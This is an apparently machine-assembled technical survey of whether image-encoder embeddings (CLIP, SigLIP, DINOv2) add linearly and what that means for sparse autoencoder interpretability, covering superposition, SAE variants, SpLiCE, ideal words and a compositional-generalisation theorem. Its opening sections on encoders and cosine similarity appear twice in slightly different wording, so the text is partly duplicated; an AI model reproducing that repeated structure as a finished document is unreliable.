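# Whether image embeddings compose linearly, and what this means for sparse autoencoder interpretability

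## Image embeddings, sparse autoencoders and the idea of concepts as directions

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a single vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers known as the picture's embedding. Photo search compares embeddings, and many systems that sort or describe pictures also start from them. The individual numbers mean little to people, so researchers train a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They hope each direction stands for something recognisable, such as a dog or snow. This assumes that the encoder represents a picture roughly as a sum of contributions from the things in it. One direct way to test this assumption is to embed two images separately and then together, and check whether the joint embedding is close to a weighted sum of the other two.

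### How encoders learn to embed

Most current image encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into small square patches and assign each patch a vector. A stack of layers then updates each vector based on the others, and a final step condenses the result into one vector. Since every patch can influence every other, the design does not guarantee that the vector for a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle equals the dog's vector plus the bicycle's. If embeddings do add in this way, training is probably a large part of the reason, so the training task matters.

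*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of OpenAI encoders, one for images and one for text, trained together on 400 million image-text pairs. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the roughly one billion false ones. After training, a text can serve as a classifier. For example, to check whether an image shows a dog, one compares its embedding with the embedding of a phrase about dogs.

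CLIP is trained to pick out each picture's true text from all the texts in the batch. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) instead treats every picture-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question. Its model, SigLIP, estimates the probability that a picture and a text belong together as $\sigma(t\,x\cdot y + b)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two embeddings, $t$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps this objective for the successor model, trains it on a collection of 10 billion images, and adds a decoder that learns to write captions and to locate the regions that captions describe.

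Meta's DINOv2 learns from images alone. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argue that captions only approximate what is in a picture, so an encoder guided by text may lose detail. They assembled 142 million images without any text and trained a "student" network to agree with a "teacher" network. The student receives one crop of a picture and the teacher another, and the student learns to produce the teacher's output. In a second task, the student receives a picture with some patches hidden and has to match the teacher's vectors for those patches. The teacher is a running average of the student's past versions, so the training needs no labels. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni (2025) reports that a scaled-up successor outperforms specialised vision systems in a broad range of settings without further training.

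SigLIP 2 was trained with captions and DINOv2 without them, but comparing the two does not quite isolate the effect of captions. Their training data also differ, so captions are only one possible explanation for any difference in how their embeddings add. For the last 20% of SigLIP 2's training, Tschannen and colleagues added a student-teacher task and a hidden-patch task taken from the DINO line of work, and these shared tasks may partly explain any similarity.

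### Length, angle and cosine similarity

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

where $x\cdot y$ is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) and $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), for instance, have cosine similarity 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. Intuition from two dimensions misleads in one respect. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all pairs of random directions are close to perpendicular. A commenter on *Alternative Models of Superposition*, a forum post by Roe and Goldstein, gives the spread of their cosine as $1/\sqrt{D}$ in $D$ dimensions, which for the 1,536 dimensions of the largest DINOv2 model comes to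 about 0.03. Embeddings of photographs are not random vectors, though, and unrelated photographs can score well above zero.

CLIP and SigLIP scale each embedding to length 1 before comparing it with others, so cosine similarity equals the dot product. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) gives several reasons for this scaling. Fixed-length vectors make training more stable. If lengths could vary, a model could also make its predictions more confident by lengthening all its vectors, without getting better at identifying which pictures belong together. And on a sphere, a tight cluster of embeddings forms a cap that a single hyperplane can separate from everything else. The scaling plays a smaller part in DINOv2's objectives, where Oquab and colleagues apply it within a term that spreads the embeddings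 of a batch apart.

Scaling embeddings to the same length discards information. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* found that an embedding's original length encodes how certain the model is about its input.

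## Image embeddings, sparse autoencoders and the idea of concepts as directions

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector of several hundred or more numbers, called an embedding. Photo search compares these embeddings, and many systems that sort or describe pictures also use them. The individual numbers are hard for people to interpret, so researchers train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They hope each direction stands for something recognisable, such as a dog or snow. This assumes that the encoder represents a picture roughly as a sum of contributions from the things in it. One direct way to test this assumption is to embed two images separately and then together, and check whether the joint embedding is close to a weighted sum of the other two.

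### How encoders learn to embed

Most current image encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into small square patches, assign each patch a vector, and pass the vectors through layers that update each vector based on the others. A final step condenses the result into one vector. Since every patch can influence every other, the design does not guarantee that the vector for a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle will equal the dog's vector plus the bicycle's. If vectors do add this way, the training task is probably a large part of the reason.

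*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million image-text pairs. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusts the encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the roughly one billion false ones. After training, CLIP can use text to classify images. For example, one can test whether an image shows a dog by comparing its embedding with the embedding of a phrase about dogs.

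CLIP's training compares each picture's true text with all the other texts in the batch. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) instead introduces SigLIP, a model trained to classify each picture-text pair separately as matching or not. SigLIP estimates the probability that a picture and text belong together as $\sigma(t\,x\cdot y + b)$, where $x$ and $y$ are their embeddings, $t$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps this objective, trains on a collection of 10 billion images, and adds a decoder that learns to write captions and locate the regions they describe.

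DINOv2, from Meta, learns from images alone. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, argue that captions only approximate what is in a picture, so an encoder guided by text may lose detail. They assembled 142 million images and trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network given a different crop of the same picture. In a second task, some patches of the picture are hidden from the student, which has to match the teacher's vectors at those places. The teacher is a running average of the student's past versions, so the training needs no captions or labels. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) reports that a scaled-up successor outperforms specialised vision systems across a broad range of settings without further training.

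SigLIP 2 was trained with captions and DINOv2 without, but they also differ in training data and share some training tasks, so comparing them does not fully isolate the effect of captions. For the last 20% of SigLIP 2's training, Tschannen and colleagues added a student-teacher task and a hidden-patch task taken from the DINO line of work. If the two encoders' embeddings add differently, captions may explain it, but so may the training data. If they add similarly, the shared tasks may be part of the reason.

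### Length, angle and cosine similarity

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

where $x\cdot y$ is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) and $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), for instance, have cosine similarity 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees.

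In a space with many dimensions, unlike in two, nearly all pairs of random directions are close to perpendicular. A commenter on *Alternative Models of Superposition*, a forum post by Roe and Goldstein, gives the spread of the cosine between them as $1/\sqrt{D}$ in $D$ dimensions. For the largest DINOv2 model, which has 1,536 dimensions, this is about 0.03. Embeddings of photographs are not random vectors, though, and the cosine between embeddings of unrelated photographs can be well above zero.

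CLIP and SigLIP divide each embedding by its length before comparing it with others, so every vector has length 1 and cosine similarity equals the dot product. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, give several reasons for this practice. Fixing the length makes training more stable. Otherwise, a model could also sharpen its predictions by lengthening its vectors, without getting better at identifying which pictures belong together. A tight cluster of embeddings on a sphere also forms a cap that a single hyperplane can separate from everything else. The scaling plays a smaller part in DINOv2's objectives, where Oquab and colleagues apply it within a term that spreads the embeddings of a batch apart.

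Scaling an embedding to length 1 discards its original length. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that this length encodes how certain the model is about its input. Scaling also rules out plain addition, because two perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 1.41, which cannot be a scaled embedding. For scaled embeddings, it therefore makes more sense to test whether the joint embedding points in the direction of some weighted sum.

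### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a network represents concepts as directions in its vector space and combines them by addition. In the notation of *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each concept $i$ has a direction $W_i$, and an input in which the concepts have strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ gets the vector $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$. The paper calls a concept a "feature", but work on sparse autoencoders also uses that word for a direction the autoencoder has learned, which corresponds to a concept only if the autoencoder has succeeded.

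The best-known evidence for concepts as directions is older and comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) note in *The Geometry of Concepts* that several papers have found these four words to be far from an accurate parallelogram. In their own tests on a language model, irrelevant directions, such as one for word length, distorted such parallelograms, and removing those directions greatly improved them.

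A space of 1,536 dimensions has room for only 1,536 mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition lets a network represent more concepts than that by allowing their directions to overlap slightly, which causes some confusion among them. The smallest interesting case has three concepts in two dimensions. "Dog", "snow" and "car" could be arrows of length 1, 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We read off how much "dog" a vector contains by taking its dot product with the dog arrow.

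| In the picture | Vector | Reading for dog | Reading for snow | Reading for car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| snow | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| dog and snow | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| dog, snow and car | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, the false readings are all negative, so a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them. When two are present, each registers at half strength. When all three are present, their arrows cancel, and the vector is the same as for an empty picture. Superposition therefore works when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once.

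Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the concepts were usually present, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of network with equally important concepts. It distinguishes a partial regime, in which directions overlap and some concepts are still not represented, from a full regime, in which all of them are. These are toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones.

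How many concepts fit in a given number of dimensions depends on what counts as storing one. Roe and Goldstein packed dozens into two dimensions by changing the training objective so that it did not penalize false readings for absent concepts. Commenters objected that this makes the task too easy, because a network also has to read its concepts back without confusing them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) quantifies the difference. Suppose there are $m$ possible concepts, of which at most $k$ are present at once. If any method of recovery is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. If each reading has to be a dot product, as in the table, the requirement grows roughly with $k^2$. In both cases $m$ can be enormous, but the number of dimensions needed rises with $k$, which matters for crowded pictures.

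### The sparse autoencoder

If an encoder adds up unknown concept directions, a sparse autoencoder is meant to find them from examples alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models, where most of the development has taken place. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies the same method to embeddings from a frozen vision model.

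Write $x$ for an embedding. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out, the autoencoder's encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, takes the dot product of what remains with each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds a second offset, and sets negative results to zero. This yields the list $z$, with one activation for each feature. The decoder multiplies each activation by the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds everything up. Those columns are the dictionary, and there are usually many more of them than the embedding has dimensions. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

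$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations times a constant $\lambda$, so activating a feature lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than the penalty it adds.

Three versions of the sparse autoencoder are in common use, and they differ in how they enforce sparsity. The ReLU version uses the penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold, sets any activation below it to zero, and penalises the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations.

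The newer versions were developed because the ReLU penalty also shrinks activations that should stay unchanged. Take an embedding that consists of exactly one dictionary direction of length 1, at strength 1. The loss is $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. TopK and JumpReLU address this by separating the choice of features from the measurement of their strength. TopK is a little rigid because it uses the same number of features for a cluttered street as for a blank wall. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this by applying the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so the number can vary between images.

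A good reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary is right. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with only one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an entry for every possible vector. Such an autoencoder would never add features together. We need other evidence to show that an autoencoder's sums correspond to anything in the image encoder.

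### Four claims that go by the name "linear"

Li and colleagues list the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders: networks compute concepts, each concept is a single direction, the directions add, and few are active at a time. They note that the last three together have been called the linear representation hypothesis, though other writers leave out sparsity. The word "linear" alone can mean at least four different claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

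The weakest form of the idea that concepts are directions is that a linear classifier can detect a concept from the embedding. For example, some weighted sum of the embedding's entries is high for pictures with a dog and low for pictures without one. This claim is only about separating the two groups, and it holds whenever the dog pictures sit together in a cap on the sphere, regardless of how the encoder arranges them within the cap.

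A stronger claim is that "dog" is a direction, meaning that moving an embedding along one fixed vector adds more dog, whatever else the picture contains. This vector need not be the one that a classifier uses to detect dogs. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the concepts "cat" and "happy". If "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product with (1, −0.75) is 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy vector. It therefore measures "cat" exactly, even though (1, −0.75) points in a different direction from the cat vector. A sparse autoencoder has both kinds of vector, with those for detecting concepts in its encoder and those for adding them in its decoder.

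Concepts can each have a direction without adding. For example, "red" and "cube" could each have a direction, but a red cube could shift the embedding by an extra amount that belongs to neither. Concepts add when there is no such extra shift. Even then, it may be impossible to recover the concepts from the embedding. In the table above, the vectors add exactly, but no classifier can distinguish an embedding with all three concepts from one with none.

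Additivity is the claim that the embedding of a combined input is close to a weighted sum of the embeddings of its parts. Suppose the embedding of picture $A$ is $D\,z(A)$, where $D$ is the matrix of concept directions and $z(A)$ lists the strength of each concept in $A$. If combining $A$ and $B$ gives a picture with concept strengths $\alpha z(A) + \beta z(B)$, its embedding is $\alpha$ times the embedding of $A$ plus $\beta$ times that of $B$. But combining pictures can also introduce new concepts. Two people side by side may register as a couple, a concept present in neither portrait, and additivity then fails even though the embedding is still a weighted sum of concept directions. Additivity can also hold when embeddings don't decompose into concept directions. For example, an encoder that embedded each half of a frame separately and averaged the results would be additive for pictures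 placed side by side, even if the vector for each half had no such decomposition.

None of the four claims implies that the map from pixels to embedding is linear. Under a linear map, halving every pixel value would halve the embedding, but an embedding scaled to length 1 cannot shrink. Elhage and colleagues expect concepts to be nonlinear functions of the input, and only the step from concepts to vector to be linear.

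A 2023 forum discussion shows how easily linearity inside a network is confused with linearity from input to output. In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, which also appeared on the author's blog as *DL models are secretly linear* (2023), a writer known as beren collected circumstantial evidence ranging from linear classifiers to merging whole models by averaging their weights. One reader asked what the inputs and outputs of the supposedly linear function were. Another suggested pixels and class scores, but was told that adding the pixels of two photographs usually gives two transparent overlays, not a scene with two objects. A sceptic who thought the basic claim wrong proposed testing it by measuring $f(x+y) - f(x) - f(y)$ on ordinary pictures. Beren replied that the map from input to output is clearly nonlinear and that the claim concerned the space inside the network,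 where one can add vectors and decode a sensible result. The sceptic's measurement would therefore not have tested beren's claim. A better test would add the vectors instead of the pixels, and combine the pictures in a way that leaves both objects intact, such as placing them in the same frame.

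## What sparse decomposition assumes, and why a trained encoder might satisfy it

A sparse method returns a sum of dictionary directions for any embedding, even if the encoder did not build the embedding by addition. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) asked under what conditions CLIP's embeddings really are such sums. Their method, SpLiCE, uses CLIP's text embeddings of 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases as its dictionary instead of learning one. It approximates an image embedding by a sum of a few of these text embeddings with positive weights. A sparse autoencoder makes most of the same assumptions.

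### Four conditions and a short proof

Bhalla and colleagues model a picture as the product of two hidden lists of numbers. The list $\omega$ gives the strength of each concept in the picture, and $\epsilon$ covers everything else, such as lighting and camera angle. A process $h$ turns the two lists into pixels, and the encoder $f$ turns the pixels into an embedding. A caption arises from the same $\omega$ by a process of its own. They then list four conditions:

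- Sparsity: only a few entries of $\omega$ are above zero.
- Invariance: changing $\epsilon$ alone does not change the embedding.
- Linearity: the embedding is a linear function of $\omega$.
- Alignment: a picture and a caption with the same $\omega$ have the same embedding.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $e_i$ be the list with a 1 for concept $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so that $\omega = \sum_i \omega_i e_i$. Invariance lets us drop $\epsilon$, and linearity gives

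$$f(h(\omega)) = f\Big(h\Big(\sum_i \omega_i e_i\Big)\Big) = \sum_i \omega_i\, f(h(e_i)) = \sum_i \omega_i c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the embedding of a picture that contains concept $i$ at strength 1 and nothing else. Sparsity makes this a short sum. Alignment then lets us replace each image vector $c_i$ with the text vector for the same concept. The last step uses a fifth assumption, missing from the list in the main text, that the text vector for a concept is the embedding of the word for it.

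The main step of the proof is the second equality, which applies linearity. The proof gives no reason to believe in linearity, so the result is close to a restatement of it. SpLiCE needs alignment and the assumption about single words only because it takes its dictionary from text. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the image embeddings, so it needs neither, but it still needs linearity. Bhalla and colleagues call linearity the most critical condition and support it with a small test on pairs of images placed on one canvas. They do not claim that any of the conditions holds exactly.

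CLIP's embeddings cannot be strictly linear, because a linear function maps an empty $\omega$ to the zero vector and CLIP's embeddings are scaled to length 1. Most image embeddings also share a large component. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions, Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of around 0.3 between photographs and near zero between photographs and captions, which contradicts alignment. They subtract the mean image embedding from images and the mean concept embedding from the dictionary, then scale everything back to length 1. After the same kind of centring, the average similarities on COCO all fall to about zero. In practice, SpLiCE therefore relies on the weaker assumption that embeddings are linear in the concepts apart from a constant offset and a rescaling. A sparse autoencoder's learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ can absorb the constant in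 the same way.

Invariance is also doubtful. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the poor match between SpLiCE's reconstructions and the original embeddings to non-semantic information in CLIP, which invariance rules out. This is less of a problem for a sparse autoencoder, since a learned dictionary can include directions for lighting or camera angle.

### Conditional independence and "ideal words"

One reason to expect addition comes from the form of CLIP's training objective. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, consider captions built from interchangeable parts, such as a colour and an object. They call the embeddings decomposable if each is a sum of one vector per part:

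$$u_{(\text{colour, object})} = u_{\text{colour}} + u_{\text{object}}.$$

Equivalently, the step from "blue car" to "green car" must equal the step from "blue house" to "green house". These four embeddings are then the corners of a parallelogram.

CLIP models the probability that a caption belongs to a picture as proportional to the exponential of the dot product of their embeddings. The logarithm of the probability is therefore the dot product plus a constant that is the same for every caption. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to four captions for two photographs (the numbers are invented):

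| Caption | Photo of a green car | Photo of a greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| a green car | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| a blue car | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| a green house | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| a blue house | 0.02 | 0.04 |

For the first photo, green is four times as likely as blue, whether the caption mentions a car or a house, so colour and object are independent given the picture. The logarithm of this ratio, $\ln 4$, is the dot product of the photo's embedding with both the step from "blue car" to "green car" and the step from "blue house" to "green house". If the two dot products are equal for a set of pictures whose embeddings span the whole space, the two steps must be the same vector. Trager and colleagues proved more generally that the caption embeddings are decomposable if and only if the parts are conditionally independent given any image.

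For the greenhouse photo, however, green beats blue by 22.5 to 1 in the house captions but by only 2 to 1 in the car captions, because "green house" can also describe a glass building of any colour. The blue-to-green steps for houses and cars therefore have different dot products with the photo, so they cannot be the same vector.

Conditional independence can hold even when attributes are correlated in the world. Most bananas are yellow, but a clear photograph shows the colour and the fruit separately. Conditional independence is less plausible for a black-and-white photograph that could show a lemon or a lime, because "yellow" and "lemon" are then likely to be right or wrong together. Even clear photographs pose a difficulty, because the parallelogram depends on the ratios between all four probabilities, including those of captions that are plainly wrong. For a photo of a green car, giving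 "a blue house" a probability of 0.02 rather than 0.0002 hardly affects the training loss, but it changes the geometry. Conditional independence in the world therefore makes approximate addition reasonable to expect but doesn't guarantee it.

When embeddings do not decompose exactly, averaging gives the closest set that does. Suppose "blue car" is at (0, 0), "green car" at (2, 0), "blue house" at (0, 2) and "green house" at (4, 2). These points would form a parallelogram, and so decompose exactly, if "green house" were at (2, 2). The overall mean is (1.5, 1). The two green captions have a mean of (3, 1), so "green" contributes the difference, (1.5, 0). The two house captions have a mean of (2, 2), so "house" contributes (0.5, 1). Trager and colleagues call these contributions "ideal words". Adding the contributions of "green" and "house" to the overall mean puts "green house" at (3.5, 2),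 0.5 from its true position. The other three captions are also off by 0.5.

The additive model can have a high R², the share of variance it explains, despite a large exception. Here R² is 0.93, even though "green" moves the embedding of a house twice as far as that of a car. Small grids also inflate R². Four unrelated random vectors in a high-dimensional space would give about 0.67, because the model has three free vectors to fit four points.

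Trager and colleagues tested ideal words by classifying photographs with CLIP. On MIT-States, whose labels pair an attribute with an object, the usual method compares each photo with 28,175 captions, while ideal words need 360 vectors. Ideal words raised accuracy on the full pair from 7.7% to 11.5%, but on UT Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs, they lowered it from 12.4% to 10.8%. Captions that named only the attribute or only the object did worse than ideal words on both datasets, scoring 10.0% on MIT-States and 8.4% on UT Zappos. This is evidence against SpLiCE's unlisted assumption, since a word's own embedding is apparently not the best vector to add.

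These results are weaker evidence for addition than they may seem. Trager and colleagues also proved that ideal words give the same prediction as the original captions whenever the most likely value of each part does not depend on the other parts. The greenhouse photo meets this condition because green is more likely than blue for both cars and houses. Yet its probabilities are incompatible with a parallelogram.

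Most of this work concerns text embeddings, where some of the regularity may come from captions sharing words. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) reports that embeddings roughly decompose even before training when the parts match separate tokens (the pieces a model cuts text into), and that other parts become decomposable only with training. Trager and colleagues did use image embeddings in a search task on 100 fashion items. To find a particular shirt in a described setting, they took the text embedding of a query about "a shirt", subtracted the mean embedding of shirt photos and added the mean embedding of five photos of that shirt. This scored 37.0 on mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right photo always comes first. PALAVRA, which trains a new token for each item, scored 28.4, and skipping the subtraction lowered the score to 22.1.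 Differences between image embeddings therefore seem to carry over to text, even though image and text embeddings themselves are not aligned.

### A theorem about unseen combinations

DINOv2 was trained without captions, so an argument from captions cannot explain why its embeddings should combine concepts by addition. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) starts instead from a property we would want in any encoder. A linear classifier trained on some combinations of concepts should also work on the rest, because nobody can collect photographs of every combination.

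Their main theorem concerns $k$ yes-or-no concepts and a fixed encoder that gives one embedding $z_c$ for each of the $2^k$ combinations $c$. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss trains one linear classifier per concept on a subset of the combinations. The permitted subsets are either all those with just over half the combinations, $2^{k-1}+1$ of them, or all those with one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept. Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

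- Divisibility: the classifiers leave a region of the space for every combination.
- Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted subset are correct on all $2^k$ combinations.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities.

If all three hold, there are vectors $u_{i,0}$ and $u_{i,1}$ for each concept $i$ such that

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}) \perp (u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) \ \text{ for } i \neq j.$$

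For two colours and two objects, this means the four image embeddings form a rectangle. The proof is easiest to follow in this case, where the permitted subsets are any three of the four images. The proof uses the known result that gradient descent on separable data converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

For the colour classifier, any three of the four images include two of one colour and one of the other, and the lone image must lie on the edge of the margin. Each image is the lone one in some set of three, and by stability every such set gives the same boundary. Both green images therefore lie on one edge of the margin and both blue images on the opposite edge.

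The widest-margin boundary is also perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. So each image has to lie directly opposite some point on the segment between the two images of the other colour. This is possible only if the two segments have equal length and lie directly opposite each other, which makes a rectangle. The two cars must be at adjacent corners, because no linear boundary could separate them from the houses if they were diagonally opposite. Uselis and colleagues extend the argument to $k$ concepts and also prove the converse, that in the same setting, embeddings with this geometry are enough for classifiers to meet all three requirements.

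The theorem also applies to pictures of several things if each concept is the presence of an object. With "contains a dog" and "contains a bicycle" as the two concepts, the rectangle gives

$$z_{\text{dog and bicycle}} = z_{\text{dog}} + z_{\text{bicycle}} - z_{\text{neither}}.$$

Each picture's embedding includes the background and whatever else all embeddings have in common, so without the subtraction, the sum would count that shared part twice.

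The theorem depends heavily on stability. Uselis and colleagues show that without it, linear classifiers can classify every combination correctly even when the embeddings do not decompose at all. Their examples use two concepts in a plane, and the failure persists however many values each concept has. They call stability an idealisation. Real encoders also do not go through the procedure it describes. The theorem assumes a fixed encoder and classifiers retrained on different subsets, whereas CLIP's encoder was itself trained, once, on a single dataset.

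The theorem also does not explain superposition, the case for which sparse autoencoders were designed, in which thousands of separate concepts overlap and each is usually absent. Perpendicular steps for $k$ concepts need at least $k$ dimensions, and Uselis and colleagues prove that linear classifiers need that many anyway to get every combination right. Superposition can use fewer dimensions only when few concepts are present at once, whereas the theorem requires success on every combination, including the one with all $k$ present. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can still have more features than the embedding has dimensions without contradicting the theorem, for example if twenty colours count as twenty features but as values of one concept.

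The larger limitation is that the theorem shows additivity is necessary only for perfect generalisation. No current encoder generalises perfectly, and the theorem does not limit how far from additive an encoder can be if its classifiers are right on, say, 90% of unseen combinations. We therefore have to measure whether a given encoder is additive.

### How closely real encoders match

Uselis and colleagues made such measurements on encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, mainly using three datasets of synthetic or controlled images that systematically cover combinations of concepts. In one of them, dSprites, the concepts are a simple figure's shape, size, colour, orientation and two position coordinates. They estimated the vector for each value, such as "square", by averaging the embeddings of all images that have it. They then calculated how much of the variance in the embeddings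 the sums of these vectors account for.

Sums of one vector per concept achieved an R² between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Every model beat the baseline, but the sums left roughly half the variance unexplained. Uselis and colleagues first projected the embeddings onto the directions that linear classifiers for the concepts use, so the R² covers only that part of the embedding. They also rescaled the directions they kept to equal variance, which prevents a few dominant directions from inflating the score.

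The results came closer to meeting the theorem's requirement that steps for different concepts be perpendicular. These steps had average cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.12, where the theorem requires 0, while steps within the same concept averaged 0.53 to 0.55. In an untrained encoder, the average between different concepts was 0.32, so training probably accounts for much of the separation.

They also trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations left out of training. Encoders with a higher R² tended to do better, and this held for DINO models as well as those trained with captions. The correlation is consistent with additivity helping generalisation, but a comparison across finished models cannot rule out that better training improves both separately. The similar scores across families suggest that an encoder can become partly additive without captions.

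### Addition on the sphere

For captions, one can write "a blue apple" and embed it. *Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why images are harder. Photographs contain more than the concepts of interest, so a picture of a red car usually also shows a road, and perhaps a driver or a blue sky. Some combinations also rarely occur in collections of real photographs, which leaves gaps in the grid of embeddings. Averaging over many photographs reduces the first problem. Estimating each concept from the available combinations gets around the second, as long as every attribute and object appears in at least one of them.

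They also replace plain addition with a version that keeps the sums on the sphere of scaled embeddings. Their method starts from the intrinsic mean $\mu$, the point on the sphere with the smallest average squared distance to the embeddings, measured along the surface. A logarithmic map, $\mathrm{Log}_\mu$, turns each embedding into an arrow in the flat space that touches the sphere at $\mu$. The arrow points towards the embedding, and its length is the angle between the embedding and $\mu$. Each concept's vector is the average of the arrows for images that show it, with every combination counted equally. Concepts add in the flat space, and the exponential map, $\mathrm{Exp}_\mu$, carries the sum back to the sphere:

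$$u_{(a,o)} = \mathrm{Exp}_\mu(v_a + v_o), \qquad \mathrm{Exp}_\mu(v) = \cos(\|v\|)\,\mu + \sin(\|v\|)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

Berasi and colleagues call embeddings that have this form geodesically decomposable, after the geodesic, the shortest path along a curved surface.

For example, let $\mu$ be (0, 0, 1), and let "green" and "house" have the arrows (0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0). Their sum has length 0.5, and the exponential map takes it to about (0.29, 0.38, 0.88). Adding the sum to $\mu$ and scaling the result to length 1 gives (0.27, 0.36, 0.89), about 2 degrees away. The gap between the two methods grows with distance from the mean. According to the supplement to *Not Only Text* (2025), CLIP's image embeddings lie on average 0.49 radians from their mean on UT Zappos and 0.78 on MIT-States, with a maximum of 1.4. The two methods differ by about 7 degrees for an arrow of length 0.78 and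 by about 26 for one of length 1.4. The curvature therefore matters more for varied collections like MIT-States than for UT Zappos, which contains only shoes.

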